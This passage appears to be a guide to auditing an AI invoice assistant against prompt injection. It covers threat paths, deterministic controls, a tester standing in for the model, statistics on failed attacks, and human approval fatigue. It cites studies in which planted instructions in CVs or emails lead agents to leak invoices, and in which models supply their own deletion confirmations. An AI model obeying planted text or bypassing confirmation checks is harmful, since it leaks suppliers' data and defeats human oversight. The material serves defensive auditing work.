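| Inputs | Emails, attachments and the clerk's requests | Invoice descriptions in the ledger, which suppliers wrote |
| Data | The sender's invoices and bank details | Old messages in the shared mailbox |
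| Tools | Read mail, look up invoices, send reply, prepare payment | Nothing |
| Credentials | One login for each tool | The mailbox login can also delete mail and forward it elsewhere |

The ledger descriptions matter because an instruction a supplier planted in March can enter the assistant's input in June, when nobody is thinking about the original email. The mailbox login matters because it allows more than reading mail, which is all the tool does. SC Media recommends keeping credentials in a separate program that makes each call in a fixed format, so the agent can choose a tool and its details but never holds the login. The firm should also replace this login with a read-only one.

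### Paths to harm

Next, the auditor lists the harms that matter to the firm and its suppliers, and traces every route by which outside text could lead to each harm.

| Harm | Path | Control on the path |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger gets a supplier's invoices | Email, ledger search, reply | Records limited to the sender; replies limited to the address on file |
| A thief gets a payment | Email, payment queue, release | Hold until a second person phones the number on file |
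| A thief gets a payment | Stolen website password, new phone number on file, call-back | None |
| The firm seems to accept a higher price | Email, reply | The clerk approves any reply with a figure that isn't in the ledger |
| The clerk misses a complaint | Email, summary | None |

The worst finding involves a stolen password. The auditor discovers that suppliers who log in to the firm's website to see their payments can also edit their phone numbers there. A thief with a supplier's password could change the number, wait a week and then email new bank details. The second person would then phone the thief to confirm them. The assistant would have done nothing wrong, so testing it with hostile emails would not reveal the problem. The firm can fix it by calling the old number whenever someone enters a new one.

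The rule about figures is only a partial control, because the agent can accept "your revised terms" in a reply without mentioning a number. The auditor records this gap and the missing control on summaries for a named manager to accept or fix.

### The controls and their tests

A control is easier to audit if everyone agrees beforehand what would count as a failure. The last column marks the deterministic controls, which ordinary software enforces.

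| Control | Objective | Evidence | Test | Failure | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Each run opens only the sender's records | Ledger account settings | Request another supplier's invoice during a run | The ledger returns it | Yes |
| Default deny | Software refuses any tool call that no rule allows | The rules and their history | Send calls with unlisted tools, extra fields and odd formats | A call runs that no rule allows | Yes |
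| Payment call-back | No money goes to a new account before a second person has phoned | Payments matched with phone records | Try to release a test payment without a call | The payment leaves | The hold is; the call relies on a person |
| Outbound limits | Invoices go only to the address on file | Mail server rules and sent mail | Add a second recipient; use a lookalike address | A copy goes anywhere else | Yes |
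| Approval | The clerk stops replies that wrongly commit the firm | Approval records, including what the screen showed | Mix test cases into ordinary work | The clerk approves more than the agreed share | No, relies on a person |
| Injection filter | Fewer hostile emails reach the assistant | Test results for the current version | Have testers adapt attacks to the filter | More attacks succeed than the agreed limit | No, relies on a model |
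| Logging | The firm can trace each action to the emails before it | Logs stored outside the assistant's reach | Trace 25 actions; try to edit the log with the assistant's logins | A link is missing or an edit works | Yes |
| Change control | No new model, prompt, tool or rule goes live untested | Version list and test dates | Compare the running versions with the list | A version is running that nobody tested | The comparison is; the decision relies on people |
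| Incident response | Staff can cut the assistant off within 30 minutes | Contact list and reports of past drills | Hold an unannounced drill | A login still works after 30 minutes | No, relies on people |

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance led by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body. They call default deny for tool calls the most critical pattern in agent security and say "the model is never the control". Rittenhouse oversees security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but CaMeL and FIDES apply the same principle.

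For incidents, they recommend revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, disabling tools and restricting data, all at once. The auditor's drill should cover all four.

The auditor also has to examine how controls that the firm describes as rules work, because some contain a model. Suppose the firm used a second model to catch replies that accept new terms without stating a figure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that attackers can also target such checks, which read untrusted text. It describes a compromise in which a model only extracts facts, such as an amount, and a fixed rule decides what to do with them. The model can still extract the wrong amount, so the auditor would test the extraction as a model and the rule as software.

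Even a check that doesn't use a model can fail if it relies on text an attacker can write. In one experiment described there, a simple check of where information came from relied on labels inside the tools' output, and a single planted line defeated it in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to match each result to the tool call that produced it.

### Putting a tester in the model's place

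To test the deterministic controls, the auditor can have a tester take the model's place in a copy of the system. The tester writes the tool calls by hand, choosing the most damaging ones available, and the surrounding software treats them like calls from the assistant. The tester then checks the mail server, ledger and bank queue to see what happened. David C estimates the damage by imagining an attacker with direct access to the tools, and this procedure turns that estimate into a test the system can pass or fail.

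During a run for Supplier A, the tester might:

- request Supplier B's invoice by number, then by name, then with the number written as text;
- send A's invoice to the right address with a stranger copied in;
- queue a payment to a verified account, then change the account number after the clerk has approved it;
- call a tool that the assistant isn't supposed to have.

The software should refuse each of these calls and log the refusal. If any call succeeds, that is a finding, even if a real email seems unlikely to lead the model to make it.

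Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared several controls in this way. They simulated an office with 13 tasks and 12 tools, and an attacker who had full control of the model and tried every attack in a library. An attack succeeded if an unauthorised action took effect. Actions that scored at least 8 out of 10 for harm, such as changing a system's configuration or sending out confidential data, counted as severe.

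| Control around the model | Attack variants it would let through, out of 33 | Runs with a successful attack | Runs with severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 92% | 62% |
| Basic checks on each call's details | 18 | 92% | 62% |
| Stricter checks on the details | 6 | 62% | 8% |
| Permissions limited to the current task | 1 | 23% | 0% |

The researchers admit that task-limited permissions did well partly because they matched the definition of an authorised action used for scoring. The comparison between basic and stricter checks is more useful to an auditor. Both let through 15 per cent of attacks when a simulated attacker made one attempt and didn't vary the format of the calls. The basic checks proved weaker only when the attacker tried variations, such as a list of recipients where the software expected a single recipient. A tester who sends each forbidden call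 once, in its obvious form, could therefore approve a control that doesn't work.

Testing whether emails can fool the model answers a different question and can reverse the ranking of the same defences. Aljumaily and colleagues also ran their tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and a fixed set of planted instructions. Marking the outside text and adding a detector stopped all 156 attacks, while task-limited permissions alone let 12 through. These results alone would lead an auditor to prefer the detector, but nobody had tried to adapt an attack to it, and no other control would limit the damage from a hostile email that got past it. With the permissions in place, the model proposed the attacker's action in 84 per cent of runs, but the only harm that got through was a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write.

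The invoice assistant needs both tests. Handwritten tool calls show which harms are possible, and hostile emails show how often the assistant will write something false in a reply that the rules permit.

### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose testers send the assistant 300 hostile emails and none works. If each had the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of this clean result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, the auditor sets this probability to 5 per cent:

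(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

If the true success rate of an attack were above 1 per cent, testers would see no successes in 300 trials less than one time in 20. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at that level of confidence. The limit is about 10 per cent after 30 trials and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A single success in 300 trials would raise the limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

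The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 emails and sent each one ten times, and every email gave the same result each time, they would have only 30 independent trials and a limit of about 10 per cent.

The limit also applies only to attacks like the ones the testers tried. If all 300 emails contained planted instructions, the test did not measure how the assistant handles forged invoices. The auditor should therefore report that none of the 300 attacks succeeded, not that the assistant resists 99 per cent of attacks. The report should also describe the types of attack and state what the testers knew and how many times they could revise each email.

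Other controls need less guesswork. If the firm paid 140 new accounts last year, the auditor can have software compare all 140 with the phone records instead of sampling them. For a fixed rule in software, the auditor learns more from testing one well-chosen case of each kind than from repeating the same test hundreds of times, provided the code hasn't changed in the meantime.

### How often people catch a harmful request

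Firms often rely on human approval when no rule can decide, and recent studies suggest that they trust it too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and were asked to approve the agent's commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

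Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But an independent study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. In it, 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. One agent ranked job candidates according to a note hidden in a CV. With a general warning at the start, participants noticed something odd in 8.6 per cent of cases. When a warning interrupted them at the suspicious output, the figure rose to only 25 per cent. Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants.

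Part of the problem is approval fatigue, in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking.

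Approval prompts also tend to leave out what the approver needs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) explains why that isn't enough, using an example close to the invoice firm. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

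The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
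| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts seemed to help too, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, although half of the requests they saw were harmful. A clerk who sees one harmful request in a thousand would probably do worse.

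Hossain and colleagues give four rules for such a screen. It should quote the user's original restriction, show the exact action as the software recorded it, state the combined effect in one sentence, and link that sentence to the evidence, with any gaps marked. For a held payment, the invoice firm's screen could show that the account isn't on file, the amount is £12,400, and the request followed an email received at 8.12 that morning. The account number should come from the bank queue, never from the assistant's summary.

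The auditor should also check that the approval comes from a person. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a tool required confirmation before deleting a note, but models supplied the confirmation themselves, and 127 of 169 planted deletions went through.

The firm also needs to limit the number of requests, since an attacker who controls the assistant can keep sending them until the clerk approves one. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, a human reviewer working without software rules eventually approved a severe action in every run. When software denied every request after the first, this happened in 17 per cent of runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also used simulated approvers, found that floods of requests always succeeded without limits and still succeeded about half the time with them. Real people may behave differently, but neither result supports using approval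 as the only barrier to serious harm.

To measure how well the clerk reviews requests, the firm can tell the clerk that it will mix harmless test cases into the ordinary work, and then do so. If the clerk stops all 20 test cases in a year, the true approval rate for such requests could still be as high as 14 per cent. That may be tolerable if the mistake is a wrong payment date. For a payment to a new account, the second person should have to enter the time of the call and the name of whoever answered. A person could still invent those details, but could no longer approve the payment just by clicking a button out of habit.

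### Reading a supplier's claim

The firm didn't build the model and can't inspect it, so the auditor has to decide how much to rely on the supplier's tests. Anthropic states that no attack succeeded against its models in an independent evaluation of auto mode, the automated reviewer in its coding agent. That is a strong result, but how much an auditor can conclude from it depends on the details of the evaluation.

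Anthropic commissioned the evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each and did not share them with Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or two other Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4 per cent. If the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 independent trials and the limit would be about 4 per cent. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models tested.

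The evaluation also provides little evidence about auto mode. The attacks succeeded in 0.09 per cent of attempts against the latest Claude models with no additional safeguards, which is about two successes if the figure covers the same three models. A drop from two successes to none could easily be luck. Anthropic's other tests are more informative. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses, and the reviewer still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

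The biggest limitation for the invoice firm is that the tests covered a coding agent with a browser, not the firm's ledger, reply tool or suppliers' emails. The auditor can accept the result as evidence that the supplier takes injection seriously and that the model resists many attacks, but not as a substitute for testing the firm's own setup.

The parties should therefore divide the work according to what each can see and change. The model's supplier can report test results for a named version and give notice before changing or withdrawing it. Whoever wrote the software around the model can show that the software refuses forbidden calls. The firm has to answer for the permissions, the list of addresses and the phone calls, because only the firm controls them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of the risk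 in their policies. The firm should also put the supplier's duties in the contract, since otherwise it may learn about a new model only when the assistant starts behaving differently.

A firm may also have little say over the safeguards in a product it buys. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often let users choose only between repeated permission prompts and a model that reviews actions, and that users may have little or no control over that model. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the auditor can't count it as a control that worked all year.

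### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the version tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording the exact version of the model, prompts, tool definitions, rules and approved memory, and treating any change as a new release that affects security. A firm that uses a model over the internet can't examine the model's files, but it can request a fixed version and log which version answered each call.

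The tests to repeat depend on what changed. If only the model changes, the deterministic controls should behave as before, so the firm can check them by repeating a few handwritten tool calls and focus mostly on testing hostile emails, since the old email results are no longer reliable. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, a warning in the prompt barely affected how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model proposed the attacker's action (67 per cent without it and 65 with it), but the same warning cut the rate from 86 to 55 per cent in a larger model of the same family.

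If the firm adds a tool, changes a rule or gives a login wider access, it has to trace the paths again. For example, a calendar tool that lets the assistant invite people to meetings would also let it send text to any address, which would bypass the limits on replies.

### What an auditor can demand

Some findings call for repairs, and others mean the firm should switch the assistant off. An auditor can also ask for things that no firm could deliver.

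| Demand or finding | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that no email can ever mislead the model | Unreasonable demand | No finite test can show it |
| Guarantee that no attack will succeed in any future test | Unreasonable demand | A new attack may work on an unchanged system |
| Show that software blocks replies to addresses not on file | Reasonable demand | The firm can test every route out |
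| Call the old number when a supplier's phone number changes | Reasonable demand | It closes a known path to a large loss for the price of a call |
| Repeat the email tests when the model changes | Reasonable demand | The old results describe another model |
| Name the manager who accepts the risk of misleading summaries | Reasonable demand | Nobody can remove this risk completely |
| Only a sentence in the prompt protects other suppliers' invoices, and the firm won't add a rule | Grounds to withdraw | One successful email causes a leak |
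| The assistant can release money to an unverified account | Grounds to withdraw until repaired | The firm can't accept this harm even once |
| Nobody can revoke the assistant's logins or trace its actions | Grounds to withdraw until repaired | The firm couldn't stop or investigate an attack |

Withdrawal can be partial. If the payment hold fails, the firm can remove the payment tool the same day and let the assistant keep answering suppliers. The auditor should also rank repairs by urgency. The changed phone number could cost the firm £50,000 next week, while a missing link in the log for one routine reply can wait.

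An auditor who demands proof that an assistant is immune to prompt injection may do harm. The firm can't provide that proof, so it will either drop a useful assistant or buy a product whose seller claims to offer it. Neither outcome protects a supplier whose invoices a single email could expose to a stranger.

### Small firms and paperwork

A fair objection is that this kind of examination suits a bank but not a firm with six employees. The nine controls involve code, mail servers and unannounced drills, and a small firm may have nobody who understands any of them. The cost also doesn't fall in proportion to the firm's size, because tracing the paths for four tools takes about as long at a small firm as at a large one.

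A small firm can reduce the audit by limiting what the assistant can do. If the assistant has no payment tool, the agent's audit doesn't need to cover the payment hold or the call-back, though the firm still needs to check new accounts before paying them by hand. If the assistant only drafts replies and the clerk sends them, the firm can drop most of the outbound tests. The assistant's supplier can also test its standard setup once and share the results with every customer, so each firm has to check only its own settings.

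This still leaves a small firm with some of the burden. It will have to trust its supplier about code it can't read, and in an office of six the second person for the call-back may be the owner. If the firm can't manage even the basic checks, it should keep any assistant with access to its bank queue switched off, because the assistant costs more than its subscription price.

Another objection is that checklists reward paperwork. A firm can write an excellent policy on call-backs while its staff never make the calls, and an auditor who only collects documents will pass the firm. This does happen, and adding more items to the list would make the problem worse.

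The best way for an auditor to examine an agent is to try to break its controls. A test payment shows whether they work, because it either leaves the bank queue or stays there regardless of the written policy. Records that software creates during normal work, such as logs of phone calls and refused tool calls, are also harder to produce just for an audit than a signed form. The auditor should change the test cases each year, because a firm that knows them in advance can prepare for only those.

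Even good tests, like paperwork, cover only what someone put on the list. None of the nine controls mentions the supplier website. The auditor found that problem by asking who could change the phone number, and would have missed it if they had started from the table.
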